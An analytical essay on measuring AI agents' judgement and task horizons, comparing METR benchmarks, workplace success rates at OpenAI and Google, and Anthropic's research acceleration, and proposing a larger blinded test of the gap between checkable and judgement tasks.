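In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, for example if it marks a competent design that METR still wouldn't run. In that case, counting only the useful designs would miss the improvement.

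A comparison with human designs would also help. Good evaluations are hard to invent, and METR's researchers may reject most of their colleagues' ideas too. If they would reject nine out of ten human designs, there is about a 35% chance that they would reject all ten of a set of AI designs of the same quality.

In the other judgement task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task in September. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) lists five tests, including a set of conceptual arguments with ratings attached. Testers can use this kind of task to measure judgement without needing a single right answer, because they can compare a model's ratings with people's. But a model then loses points whenever it disagrees with the raters, even when it is right and they are wrong.

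Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that supports his view. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, including Peter Kirgis, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

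The agents' logs show where their judgement failed. They proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them because of poor or made-up data. When their own AI-written reviews identified problems that the experts would later raise, they added caveats to their findings instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. The logs are stronger evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because giving up early on a good idea is a mistake regardless of who reviews the paper.

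### Minutes at work and hours on the benchmark

Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's graph, thinks such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares them with records OpenAI and Google have published of their own staff's use of AI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for failures of the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

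Those benchmark estimates come from a rule of thumb that each five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the 80% horizon, not from measurements of the models themselves. An error of five points would change Naam's multiples by a factor of two.

The benchmark and workplace figures are also based on the speeds of different people. METR bases task length on generally skilled programmers, as Naam acknowledges, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers mostly know their projects. A full tenfold correction would cut the multiples from 33 and 41 to about three and four. If horizons double every four months, that would mean the workplace lags the benchmark by seven or eight months, rather than that the benchmark fails fundamentally. However, ten is the top of the estimated range, so the correction may be smaller. Naam also argues that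 the gap is growing, in which case the lag would grow too.

Whether it is growing depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's two length groups centre on about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. Drawing METR's type of curve through the agents' success rates at those lengths gives a rough estimate of both horizons.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
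| October | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. These figures are imprecise because they come from four rounded percentages, and the 80% estimates extrapolate the curve to jobs much shorter than any in the data. But the contrast fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts implied.

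Uneven skills could produce this contrast. Suppose an agent always completes one kind of job but completes another kind only 30% of the time, regardless of length. If its work is split evenly between the two at every length, its overall success rate is always 65%, so it has no 80% horizon. To reach 80% across everything researchers ask for, an agent has to be fairly good at its worst kinds of work. METR's original tasks were nearly all software jobs that a program could score, so an agent with weaknesses elsewhere could still get a long horizon. Naam's short horizons may therefore partly measure jaggedness, and a forecast that treats task length as the only obstacle would not account for it.

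How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. A researcher who can immediately tell whether a job has worked gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Survey answers are weak evidence of productivity, though, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

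Better evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, described in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If so, agents can greatly speed up a laboratory's research even though they reliably finish only short jobs on their own.

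This doesn't refute Naam's main point. METR measured the acceleration on tasks that are easy to score, so its result can't show that benchmarks reflect the rest of the work. Anthropic also had most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure removed from the public version. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's conclusion as confirming what the laboratories had been saying, but notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would want to see that analysis because weak research judgement would be one such bottleneck.

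### A gap at one date, or a widening one?

None of these records shows that the gap between checkable and judgement tasks is widening. OpenAI's figures for broad categories cover only one period, August to October, and its trend since March groups jobs by length instead. The gap between the two length groups rose only slightly, from 10 to 11 percentage points, and in log-odds it narrowed from 0.69 to 0.46. That would be mildly reassuring if long jobs were the ones needing most judgement, but nobody has shown that they are.

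METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" over a year. In the same period, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold. These two changes can't be compared directly, so the ratings show that judgement is improving but not whether it is falling further behind. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

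To measure the change, a tester would have to give successive models and people the same two sets of tasks, one checkable and one not. For the judgement tasks, experts should score old AI work, new AI work and human work mixed in random order, without knowing which is which. Otherwise their standards may rise as they get used to better AI, which could hide real progress. They should also score the work on a scale, because a count of useful designs could stay at zero even as the designs improve.

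The test would have to be large. If success rates are near 50% and each of the two kinds of task has n independent results at each of the two dates, the standard error of the change in the gap is

√(4 × 0.25 ÷ n) = 1 ÷ √n.

For a change of 10 percentage points to be twice its standard error, 400 tasks have to be scored at each date. A computer can score 400 programs overnight, but an expert who spends an hour on each evaluation design would take about ten working weeks to assess 400 of them, at each date. Reusing tasks at both dates would somewhat reduce the number needed, but the tasks would then have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them.

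A company could do part of this analysis with records it already has. OpenAI could recalculate its March and October success rates as if researchers had delegated the same mix of jobs, by kind and length, in both months. It could also publish how the success rate changed for each kind of job, and ask researchers to record, before an agent starts, whether a program could check the result.
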